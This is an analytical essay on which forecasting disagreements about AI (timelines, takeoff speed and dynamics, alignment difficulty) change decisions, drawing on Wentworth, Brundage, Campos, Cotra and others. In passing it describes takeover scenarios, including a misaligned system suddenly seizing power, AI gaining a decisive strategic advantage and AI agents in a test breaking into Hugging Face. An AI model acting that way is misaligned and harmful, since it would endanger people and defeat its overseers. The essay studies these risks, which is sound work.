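# Which disagreements matter most in AI forecasting: timelines, takeoff speed, takeoff dynamics or alignment difficulty

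## What is being forecast, and when a disagreement changes a decision

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach specified levels of ability, and what will happen when it does. Much of their work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some forecasters think these developments could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the world against human wishes. Others think takeover is very unlikely, and the two groups tend to make different recommendations.

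For a long time, different expected dates for AGI seemed to explain why people disagreed about AI risk and policy. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra recalls that a decade ago people often argued about whether AGI was more than a century away or perhaps only twenty years. Today, she writes, even people who doubt the danger often expect AGI within ten years or five, but they still disagree enormously with others about the risk and about policy. This is her impression of a debate she knows well, and she gives no survey figures. If it is roughly right, the date of AGI can't be the whole explanation. Other possible explanations are disagreements about how fast AI improves after AGI, what course the change takes, and how hard it is to make such systems do what their developers intend.

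### The four quantities

*Timelines* are forecasts of the year in which AI crosses a named threshold. A probability distribution (say, 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040) is better than a single year because it shows how unsure the forecaster is. Readers can badly misread a forecast if they mistake one threshold for another. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, gives separate dates for superintelligence and for an "Automated Coder", which is AI that fully automates coding. These dates can also depend heavily on one assumption. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an example in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing the AI Futures Model's assumption about whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR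 regards this as a weakness of the model.

*Takeoff speed* is how much calendar time passes between AGI and superintelligence, or between two other stated levels of AI ability or impact. METR counts the time until an AI outperforms human AI researchers as part of timelines, and the time from then to superintelligence as takeoff. If two people expect the same events in the same years, but one of them calls a weaker system AGI, that person will report an earlier AGI and a longer takeoff even though the two forecasts are the same. Cotra suspects that something like this happens, because the people with the very shortest timelines disproportionately have a milder sort of AGI in mind.

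*Takeoff dynamics* covers the features of a takeoff that can vary while its length stays fixed. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in a textbook by the French centre for AI safety, lists three. Continuity is whether abilities grow along predictable trends or in jumps, and the textbook treats it as a measure of surprise. Homogeneity is how alike the leading systems are. If most of them descend from a few base models, one flaw could affect them all at once, though one fix might also work for them all. Polarity is whether one developer or system pulls far ahead or several stay level. A large enough lead would give its holder a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to impose its will on everyone else. Takeoff dynamics also includes whether better software could drive the acceleration alone or whether it would also need more chips and factories.

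*Alignment difficulty* is how much work, time and new understanding it takes to make very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. At the easy end, the ordinary routine of testing a system, finding faults and correcting them keeps working as systems become more capable. At the hard end, the routine fails at some level of ability, and developers need an understanding that nobody yet has. Alignment difficulty has no natural unit, unlike a date or an interval. Whether developers can overcome it also depends on takeoff speed. If a problem needs five years of work on systems close to the dangerous ones, developers could manage it in a ten-year takeoff but would have no hope in a six-month one. Two people can therefore agree about the difficulty and still disagree about whether developers will overcome it.

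### Yardsticks for takeoff speed

The classic measure of takeoff speed, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book.

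Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed in 2018 that needs only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. World output has recently taken about two decades to double, and a four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past periods that would count as fast by the same ratio, when the economy doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before within four times as many. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard, but he found two earlier periods that were fast, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, for which records are sparse, and another between 4,000 and 3,000 BC.

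In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from a point before AGI. He estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His model's median estimate is about three years. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace every human at those tasks. He concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

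These yardsticks measure two different things, which Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calls capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves, and impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. Bostrom's yardstick and Davidson's 20%-to-100% interval concern capabilities, while Christiano's concerns impact. Capabilities takeoff could be fast and impact takeoff slow if regulation or a shortage of equipment held back very capable AI for decades. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two, if regulation kept AI's economic effect near zero until a misaligned system suddenly seized power.

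Kokotajlo objects to using gross domestic product (GDP), national or worldwide, for this purpose at all. He argues that the important date for risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a catastrophe. More capable AI causes both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may come from different capabilities and follow after different delays. Accelerating the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Gaining political or military control might take less time, and it might need only one very capable system that is far too expensive for ordinary business. He draws a parallel with European conquest, since European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

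Kokotajlo does not claim to have shown that the point of no return will come first. He only has to show that the two events could easily fall years apart in either order, which would make growth figures a poor guide to when the point of no return arrives. He would rather judge the speed of takeoff by conditions in the run-up to that point: whether smaller failures give warning, how diverse the AI systems are, how widely people worry about the risk, how many projects share the lead, and how strange and fast-changing the world has become. No statistical office publishes an index of these conditions, whereas Christiano's test has a clear answer. Christiano also defends output as a good indicator of other changes, including military advantage. Davidson reports GDP figures but puts more emphasis on measures of capability, because he accepts that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities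 do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. The test would miss this outcome, because there would be no one-year doubling beforehand and no one left to record one afterwards.

The word "slow" has also caused confusion. A takeoff that counts as slow by Christiano's test can be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, writes in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that newcomers hear the phrase as a forecast of distant AGI, when those who use it often mean that progress will be smooth. He adds that a smooth takeoff may even finish sooner, because AI starts contributing to AI research earlier, and he prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". Astral Codex Ten, a blog that had itself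 used the old term, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply. An official who reads "slow takeoff" in a briefing might conclude that existing institutions will have decades to adapt. Giving the expected length, as in "a three-year takeoff", avoids the problem.

### Two senses of "matters"

A disagreement can matter because it explains why people estimate the risk differently. Suppose one person puts the chance of AI takeover at 5% and another at 50%. Each then adopts the other's view of takeoff speed, keeps their other beliefs, and estimates the chance again. If most of the gap closes, takeoff speed was a *crux* for them, a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger one.

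A disagreement can also matter because it is *decision-relevant*, meaning that a plausible change in the forecast would change the best action. Davidson says takeoff speed affects both the size of the risk and the right response to it, because a faster takeoff, other things equal, leaves less time for warnings and for alignment research on systems close to the dangerous ones, and makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. Cotra similarly attributes disagreement over both risk and policy to disagreement over takeoff speed.

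Support for one of these two claims is not automatically support for the other. The people at 5% and 50% might differ because they disagree about alignment difficulty, yet both want outsiders to test the most capable systems before release. Two other people might agree that the risk is 20%, but one leaves a doctorate unfinished because they expect AGI in three years, while the other completes the degree because they expect it in twenty.

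### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an organisation can pay for one of two programmes. Training newcomers to the field is worth 10 if AGI is more than five years off, because they will have time to become useful, and 0 otherwise. Immediate work by experienced staff is worth 4 either way. If *p* is the probability that AGI is more than five years off, training has an expected value of 10*p*, so the organisation should choose it over immediate work only if *p* is above 40%.

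The size of a disagreement about timelines is a poor guide to whether it changes a decision. Forecasters who give probabilities of 60% and 90% should both choose training, but forecasters who give 35% and 45% should choose differently, because the threshold for choosing training lies between their estimates.

The *value of information* is how much better one expects to do by learning the answer before choosing:

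> Value of information = (expected value of choosing after learning the answer) − (expected value of the best choice now)

An organisation that knew the answer would train newcomers if AGI was more than five years off and do immediate work otherwise, so the first term is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*). The second term is the larger of 10*p* and 4. When *p* is 60%, the difference is 7.6 − 6 = 1.6, and when *p* is 90%, it is 9.4 − 9 = 0.4.

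| Chance that AGI is more than five years off | Training newcomers | Immediate work | Best choice now | Expected value if the answer comes first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3.5 | 4 | Immediate work | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 45% | 4.5 | 4 | Training | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 6 | 4 | Training | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 4 | Training | 9.4 | 0.4 |

The value of information peaks at the threshold, where it reaches 2.4, and falls on either side. These figures are for a perfect answer, and real research is worth less. A study that will move the forecaster at 60% to either 50% or 70% is worth nothing for this decision, because training remains the better choice in both cases. A study that will move that forecaster to 30% or 90% with equal chance is worth 0.5, because half the time the organisation switches.

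Even when two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold and so lead to different actions, an organisation may lose little by acting on the wrong one. If 45% is the right forecast and the organisation acts on 35%, it loses only 0.5 in expectation. If 90% is right and it acts on 10%, it loses 5.

The threshold depends on the payoffs, which in turn depend on the other quantities. If immediate work were worth 7, perhaps because a fast takeoff would leave little chance to do it later, the threshold would rise to 70%. The forecasters at 60% and 90% would then make different choices, even though their timelines had not changed. Whether timelines are decision-relevant therefore depends on which decision is at stake and what the forecaster believes about the other quantities.

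Several kinds of evidence can help show which disagreements matter. Arguments can show how a forecast would affect a risk or a choice, and calculations can show how large the effect would be under stated assumptions. Experiments and surveys with forecasters can test which disagreements account for their different risk estimates. Joint statements by opponents show which recommendations they share despite disagreeing. Organisations' decisions show what people did when forecasts or evidence changed, though money and competition also shape those decisions.

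## Arguments that the date of AGI rarely changes what to do

In the invented example, forecasters could disagree widely about the date of AGI and still make the same choice, because their estimates fell on the same side of a threshold. Some people who work on AI risk think most real decisions are like this. They complain that people who already take the danger seriously spend too much time arguing about when AGI will come. They don't claim that AGI is far off or that the danger is small.

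### Wentworth's two windows

The shortest version of the argument comes from an alignment researcher, John Wentworth (2022), writing as johnswentworth in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*. He asks what someone doing alignment research should work on, and reasons roughly as follows:

1. At any given time, it would take about 18 months to implement the best alignment idea available, run some basic tests and deploy it.
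2. If takeoff is closer than that, researchers have no time to find a better idea and should get on with the one they have. (Wentworth leaves this step unstated, but the argument needs it.)
3. If takeoff is further off, they do have time, so they should build up their understanding and run whatever experiments would teach them most.
4. The advice in step 3 is the same whether takeoff is 10, 30 or 100 years away.

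Decisions about people have a longer window. Suppose an organisation can hire either a brilliant newcomer who needs three to five years of study before making important progress, or an experienced researcher who can contribute now but probably won't improve much. The newcomer is a poor choice if AGI is three years away. If AGI is more than about five years away, Wentworth thinks the field should invest heavily in recruitment and mentoring, and the exact date again makes little difference.

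The figure of 18 months comes from his view of software engineering. He says a competent team can finish a fairly complicated project in that time, and a team that takes longer has usually run into an unsolved research problem. He thinks six months would probably be enough, but adds the rest because people underestimate how long projects take. His general point doesn't depend on the exact figure. When a commenter asked what he would do if implementation took five years, he said he would care a little about the difference between 10 and 100 years, but would still mostly not care about the difference between 30 and 100.

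The same reasoning applies to any action that takes time to pay off. An action that takes *L* years helps only if AGI is more than *L* years away, so the only part of the forecast that matters is the probability that AGI arrives within *L* years. Forecasters who agree on that probability can disagree about later years without it affecting whether the action is worth taking. But dates are unimportant in practice only if few useful actions take a long time to pay off, and several of Wentworth's critics think that many do.

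Wentworth grants that whether AGI arrives in 10, 30 or 100 years may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. If he is right, two people who expect AGI at different times could rate the danger differently but would have little reason to work on different things.

### Brundage's case from policy work

Miles Brundage (2022) came to a similar view from AI policy in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at OpenAI. He lists things that he thinks people should do as quickly as possible on any reasonable timeline, including agreeing on norms for what AI researchers publish, assessing risks more rigorously, improving coordination among developers, getting competent people into companies and governments, and starting serious regulation. Much of this is worth doing for present systems anyway, and it gives the people involved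 practice for the next ones. He accepts that AGI in one year would call for different actions from AGI in a hundred, but he thinks people seriously debate a narrower range.

Brundage also thinks timeline research had already achieved much of what it could. One of its purposes was to persuade people to take the possibility of AGI this century seriously. By 2022 the evidence for doing so included surveys of AI researchers, statements from leaders of the field and a book by Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. Slightly more evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade anyone who still disagreed.

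The other purpose was to inform decisions, and here he draws on his own experience. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at handling language and generating images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to examine each system, deal with risks that nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate across organisations. In about a decade of policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped a lot. He admits this claim is hard to justify well because it is about an absence of evidence.

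He said he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research, in ways that the older evidence could not have justified. Realistic examples where different timelines within a reasonable range would lead to substantially different policies would also change his mind, as would signs that timeline work was a good stepping stone to other valuable work.

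Brundage later did change his mind, but for another reason. In October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. On this view, a forecast can affect whether a government acts at all, even if it has no bearing on what the government ought to do. He doesn't report finding policies that are right on one timeline and wrong on another. His argument is in tension with his earlier view that better evidence would persuade few of the remaining doubters, though officials who have never looked at the question may be easier to persuade than people who have looked and disagreed.

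### Research that needs more than 18 months

In step 3 of his argument, Wentworth treats all research beyond the 18-month mark as one activity. A technical researcher commenting on Brundage's post would choose different work depending on the timeline. With five years left, this person would scale up the most promising existing methods, whatever their faults. With ten, they would try to make conceptual progress that others could scale up later, and with twenty they would spend more time clarifying the problems and mentoring newcomers. On this view, the ratio between two timelines matters more than the gap, so the difference between five and ten years matters much more than the difference between 20 and 25. The example is a counterexample to the claim that everything beyond 18 months calls for the same work, though the researcher only guesses that between a quarter and a half of AI safety researchers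 would find better timeline estimates similarly useful.

Wentworth answered this kind of objection in an exchange about long theoretical projects, such as working out what it means for a system to be an agent. A commenter thought such projects could have large payoffs, but only after years of investment. Wentworth disagreed and called this a crux. He expects the most important theoretical progress to come from problems that hold up many approaches at once, with each advance on such a problem making new strategies possible along the way. If he is right, a researcher can start on the deepest problems without asking whether there will be time to finish, but not if some of the best projects yield nothing until they are complete.

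Another commenter on Wentworth's post, jacob_cannell, thinks the relevant lead time is longer than it looks, because ideas have to reach the people who build the system. When the Wright brothers were testing their first aircraft, the basic principles of aerodynamics had been known for decades, and it was too late to influence that part of the work. Likewise, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the early theory behind it probably exists already. Someone who starts a research career now and gets their first results in five years may then find that the developers have already settled on a design.

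*Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* accepts most of Wentworth's premises but rejects his conclusion. It estimates that AGI is about ten years away, plus or minus five, and adds a roughly 5% chance that some little-studied type of AI will start improving itself explosively within five years. It argues that mentoring and slow research lose some expected value because there might be as little as five years left. This is true, but a 5% chance of losing the benefit takes only 5% off the value of a training programme, which would seldom change the choice. The post's main proposal is a secure facility for testing dangerous models. It argues for starting now because the facility will be necessary eventually, so building it too early wastes nothing. That reasoning is closer to Brundage's position than to a plan that depends on the date.

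### The date as a clue to what kind of AI comes first

Daniel Paleka, commenting on Wentworth's post, argued that the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current ones if AGI arrives within ten years, but may not if it takes 10 to 30. This matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, because much of what researchers learn about transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, might be useless for another design. He thought only one group of ideas from the results that the AI company Anthropic had published that year had a chance of carrying over.

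Wentworth agreed that the type of AI matters a great deal, and even said that timeline research is valuable mainly for the evidence it produces about type. But he thought researchers should then ask directly which type of AI will take off first. In his view, the type influences the date, not the other way around.

Adam Jermyn replied that the influence can run the other way, from the date of AGI to the kind of AGI that comes first. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would be much further off, and researchers would have time to discover more efficient designs that nobody can build today, so one of those would be more likely to come first. Wentworth accepted a narrower version of this point, that how long the current type of AI would need to reach takeoff helps determine whether something else gets there before it. His advice still holds for someone choosing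 a research topic, who needs to know whether the work will apply to the first dangerous systems and has no direct use for the year. But answering that question involves estimating how long the current approach will take, so timeline research can't be as separate from it as he suggests.

### Spending that depends on the odds

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments on Brundage's post. Some projects could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Funding a preferred AI company would be one, and others might involve chip production or political spending in the United States. To decide whether such a project is worth its price, a funder needs to estimate the probability of AGI within a given period. If that probability doubles, the funder should be willing to pay twice as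 much for the same result.

As an invented example, suppose a project is worth $1 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. The funder should pay up to $100 million if the probability of AGI by then is 10%, and up to $200 million if it is 20%. If the project costs $150 million, a disagreement between 10% and 20% determines whether to fund it. Another comment in the exchange applies the same arithmetic to spending on other causes. A technology that needs 30 years to have any effect loses more than half its importance if the median date for AGI is 20 years away, because AGI will probably have changed everything before the technology is ready.

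After being referred to Shulman's comments, Wentworth used the example of buying chips or chip companies. He argued that chipmakers would raise prices within months, increase production within about two years and face new competitors within about five. The purchase would therefore restrict supply only briefly, and nobody would seriously consider it unless AGI was about five years away. This is a reasonable objection to buying up chips, but it doesn't answer Shulman's general point, because Wentworth's rule is about which activity to choose, and the right amount to spend on an activity can change with every change in the probability.

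Brundage conceded that if he rewrote the post, he would probably mention large investments in an AI company as a prominent counterexample. He still thought the case for such investments depended less on timelines than it might appear, since influence over the company would be useful on longer timelines too. If an investment turned out to be a mistake, he thought it would probably be for another reason, such as worsening competition between developers.

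### Campos's list for AGI before and after 2030

Brundage had asked for realistic cases in which different timelines lead to different policies. In December 2022, Siméon Campos offered a list in a reply written with Amber Dawn Ace. He claims that the best actions do change if timelines differ by more than a couple of years, and he uses 2030 as the dividing line.

| | If AGI comes before 2030 | If AGI comes after 2030 |
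|---|---|---|
| What Campos expects | An organisation already trying to build AGI builds it (85%); chip supply is still concentrated (60%); national policy has no strong positive effect (70%) | More companies are in the race (90%), and some governments (80%); there are more chip suppliers (90%); China is more likely to lead than it would be before 2030 (85%) |
| What he favours | Promoting a security mindset in AI companies (85%); outreach to senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%); wariness of large coordination efforts (80%); work on how companies govern themselves (75%); not publicising AGI risk to the general public (60%) | Building the wider community of people concerned about the risk (90%); building an AI safety community in China (80%); coordinating with national governments (65%) |

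Many of these entries depend on longer lead times than Wentworth's. Campos thinks it would probably take more than seven years to shift public opinion enough for the US government to adopt strong measures. A computer science undergraduate who becomes interested in AI safety through a community builder may not do their best work for many years. Campos's clearest example of a decision that changes with timelines involves a funder who badly wants a certain organisation to exist and has found good but not ideal founders. The funder should probably wait a couple of years for better ones if AGI is likely after 2030, but probably not if it is likely before then.

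The 90% for community building in the second row is Campos's confidence that it is more promising if AGI comes after 2030 than before, not the chance that it will succeed. As one commenter complained, the figure doesn't show how much more promising it would be. Community building could be slightly less valuable on short timelines and still be the best option on both. Most of the list therefore shows that the date affects how valuable an action is, but not that it changes which action is best.

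Another commenter objected to planning around a single date. When someone's median moves by two years, their probability of AGI by any given year changes by only a few percentage points, so a risky plan that helps only if AGI comes early may not be worth its downsides if it doesn't. Campos agreed that large funders should plan for their whole probability distribution. But he thought this was too much trouble for individuals and small organisations, and that they would do better to choose a date by which they want to have solved their part of the problem.

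Nearly four years later, some of Campos's premises have held up better than others. He named OpenAI and DeepMind as the companies most likely to build AGI and doubted that anyone could catch up from scratch within a couple of years. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) puts an Anthropic model at the top of the Artificial Analysis intelligence index. Campos hadn't named Anthropic, but it already existed when he wrote, so this fits his broader claim about newcomers. xAI, which started in 2023, fits that claim less well. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (9to5Mac, August 2026) reports the company's claim that its newest model matches recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although this is the company's own assessment, xAI has come much closer to the front than he expected of a newcomer.

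Campos's low expectations of governments look more accurate. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The European Union, which he had thought better placed to act than national governments, has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

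Campos advised against publicising AGI risk to avoid alerting governments to how powerful AGI might be, and said that the advice held only while they knew little about it. That condition no longer holds. By September 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Yet anyone following the dates in his table would still keep quiet, because it is not yet 2030. Wentworth's advice about types of AI also applies here. Campos was using the date to estimate how much governments would know, which can now be checked directly.

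### Elmore and plans that don't depend on the date

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, goes further than Brundage. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced models. She thinks it has been clear for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe is too high and too close, and that a pause would be the right response whether AI then moved faster or slower than expected. She argues that a plan is too fragile if it has to change every time a new model comes out.

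She also describes seeing people make the mistake of giving up a project that would peak in 2029 and losing months looking for a faster one, which is usually worse. They behave as if work counts only if they finish it by the median date for AGI. But a project can do good before it peaks, and if the date really is a median, there is an even chance that AGI will come later.

This is a good criticism of people who revise their plans month by month. It is weaker when timelines differ by years. One commenter who agreed that people discuss timelines far too much still thought that timelines of 2, 5 and 20 years called for different decisions, and Elmore says that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines. Her argument also depends on the pause being a good proposal. Even if the pause is worth supporting on every timeline, working on it may not be the best use of a particular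 person's time on all of them.

A campaign for a pause may also need to consider the date. A commenter raised with Elmore Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early may spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that nobody can time a campaign that precisely, and that a pause is more likely to follow an alarming accident if the public already knows the idea. She also thinks a movement gains influence by using it, rather than having a fixed amount to save for the right moment. If she is wrong about that, her own campaign needs a forecast to decide when to use its influence.

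Another comment on her post describes a case in which AI arriving a year or two earlier or later could change what to do. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might specialise in one of the two main American parties. The more likely transformative AI is to arrive before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, the more reason they have to specialise in the Republicans. On longer timelines, specialising in the Democrats makes more sense, because they have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency. Wentworth's windows leave out this threshold because it depends on the electoral calendar rather than on how long a task takes.

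### When AGI may be less than five years away

Wentworth did say that dates matter once there is a nontrivial probability of takeoff inside the window, and he noted that most people estimating timelines in 2022 were very confident that takeoff wouldn't happen within 18 months. His windows also move forward as time passes. Counted from October 2026, the 18 months run to April 2028 and the five years to October 2031. A forecast of AGI in 2031 was therefore outside the five-year window when he wrote but is now inside it.

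Many forecasts have also moved earlier. The AI Futures Project reported in 2026 that AI had improved at coding faster than its forecasters expected. One of them, Kokotajlo, had previously estimated that an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, 80% of the time, to automate coding fully. He had since lowered that to one year. Metaculus (July 2026) listed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. If that is the median, the probability of such a system before October 2031 is substantial but less than half.

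The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) expects AGI in 2050, under a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives before 2100. Someone who gives AGI very little chance before the 2040s can still follow Wentworth's rule and ignore the exact date. For forecasters closer to the Metaculus figure, the same rule makes the date relevant to decisions about recruitment and training.

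With the payoffs in the invented example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 45% chance of arriving within five years should still choose to train people, even though the date is relevant to that choice. Learning whether AGI will arrive in that time would be worth 1.8 to this forecaster, compared with 0.4 to one who gives it a 10% chance.

The 18-month window may be shrinking. Wentworth accepted that if alignment ideas become quicker to implement, the period in which dates matter becomes shorter too. Faster coding could shorten the window while also bringing AGI closer, so the chance of takeoff inside it may not have risen as much as the forecasts alone suggest. But tests and deployment decisions also take time, and better coding may not speed them up as much.

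Short timelines might also be a weaker reason to avoid slow research than they first appear. Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that human researchers don't have to finish what they begin, because AI systems can take over any line of research developed now once they are able to do alignment research themselves. Work that would take people decades could then produce results much sooner. A reply to Nesov's post points out that preparing work for AI systems implies somewhat different priorities from preparing to finish it oneself, so the date could still affect what a researcher does within a project. Nesov's argument also requires those AI systems to be trustworthy enough to do the work and to have time to do it before the danger arrives.

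Wentworth's rule also depends on choosing the right date. Toby Ord, discussing his essay *Broad Timelines*, notes that even with a precise definition of AGI, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters must still work out how that event relates to the deadline for alignment. A newcomer who begins five years of training in 2026 will be ready in 2031. If AGI arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows within weeks, the training will have been wasted. If the takeoff instead lasts three years, and people can still contribute to alignment research during it, the newcomer may be ready in time to help with the systems that matter most.

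## Arguments that takeoff speed changes who must act and what is at stake

The length of the takeoff could also change what that newcomer should do. If the takeoff lasts three years, companies and governments might have thousands of people working on the same problems by the time the training ends.

### Who does the alignment research

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this argument in April 2022 in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*. He calls a takeoff slow if AI is already a very big deal before anyone builds AGI, and fast if it isn't. The argument runs roughly as follows:

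1. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022.
2. Few new people therefore become worried, and those who already are do most of the alignment research.
3. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems show up first in systems too weak to threaten humanity. The companies that build those systems work on the problems for their own reasons.
4. People worried about extinction should then look for the parts of the problem that industry won't deal with by default, and work on those.

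If takeoff is fast, an alignment researcher only has to identify the technical problems that need solving and try to solve them. If it is slow, the researcher is in effect collaborating with a much larger group of future engineers, who will have better systems to study but may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. Choosing a project then involves predicting what those engineers will notice and when they will notice it.

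Shlegeris, for example, changed his mind about methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He used to think most developers would never have come up with them. By 2022 he expected developers to use simple versions anyway, because a company that already relies on its AI to answer questions will obviously use it to help check the next model's answers. If he is right, researchers add little by inventing the simple versions and more by working out where they will fail as systems become more capable.

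The same reasoning has consequences for persuasion and government, though he doesn't spell them out. If takeoff is fast, campaigners have to persuade people by argument because they can't count on a frightening accident to do it, and governments have to pass any useful law before they have seen much go wrong. If takeoff is slow, accidents will persuade many people who ignore the arguments now, so it may be more useful to have proposals ready and to give governments the powers and technical staff to act on a warning. A law that applies only once AI reaches some level of ability is reasonable in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it might be too late to act by the time officials confirmed that a system had reached that level.

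Several commenters thought a slow takeoff would help less than Shlegeris supposed. One agreed that problems would appear early, but expected companies to train their systems in ways that hide them. In this commenter's view, companies fix the faults customers see and complain about, and have little reason to look for others. Someone replied that people would notice anyway, just as they noticed that Facebook's news feed was optimising for clicks. The first commenter answered that companies do fix noticeable faults like that one, and that there are no well-known examples of hidden ones because most people haven't noticed them.

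Another commenter doubted that industry's work would carry over to AGI. The makers of a self-driving car might correct its behaviour with a thousand special rules, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs, none of which would help align a more general system. A third thought basic research should start now even if a slow takeoff were certain. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research needs *N* + 1, research that starts when takeoff does will finish too late, however large *N* is. Adding people can't always make up for lost time, and ideas such as evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win general acceptance. This is a good reason not to leave all the slow work to industry, though it remains unclear from this argument which work is slow.

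The first step of the argument has already failed as a prediction. The danger looks much more obvious than it did in April 2022, especially since July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR. But the rest of the takeoff could still be fast, with AI having major effects for years before AGI and then going from AGI to superintelligence in a few months. Industry and governments would be working on alignment by then, as in Shlegeris's slow case, but they would have very little time with the systems most like the dangerous ones.

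### Cotra's yardstick and her three pictures

In her post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra is more concerned with what AI will be able to do to the world, and how soon. She measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress the fields will make in each calendar year after that. A year of progress here means the average annual progress made by human scientists and engineers over the last 20 years or so. Because everyone who answers assumes the same date for full automation, any remaining disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

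On the fast view, AI takes over AI research and, within months, becomes vastly more capable than any human. Meanwhile, people outside the AI companies see little change in physical technology. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the AI creates technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology, computer emulations of whole brains and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

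On the slow view, AI also accelerates its own improvement, but only as it automates the physical side of the work, including chipmaking. Progress in physical technology speeds up more gradually, and people see signs of this before AI can do everything a scientist does. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years.

Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will either speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives one version of this view. He argues that products such as self-driving cars have to fail and learn in real conditions, which takes time.

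### What a six-month lead is worth

Cotra thinks these different pictures explain much of the disagreement over whether the first country to develop AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If a rival is *L* calendar years behind, and technology advances *r* old-style years per calendar year, the leader's technology is *r* × *L* old-style years ahead. The rates in this table are illustrations, not Cotra's forecasts.

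| Old-style years of progress per calendar year | What a six-month lead is worth | Calendar time for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 100 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 50 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 1 year |
| 400 | 200 years | 3 months |

If technology advances at twice its usual pace, a country six months behind has technology that is one year out of date, which is unlikely to decide a war. At 100 times the usual pace, its technology is 50 years out of date, like a mid-1970s air force facing a current one. Cotra writes of a six-month lead becoming a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would require at least 400 times the usual pace.

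The calculation assumes that the rival stays exactly six months behind. In practice, the rival might steal the leader's models or attack before the gap opens, and the leader would still have to manufacture the weapons it had designed. These complications could easily cancel a one-year advantage, but a 50-year advantage would be much harder to cancel.

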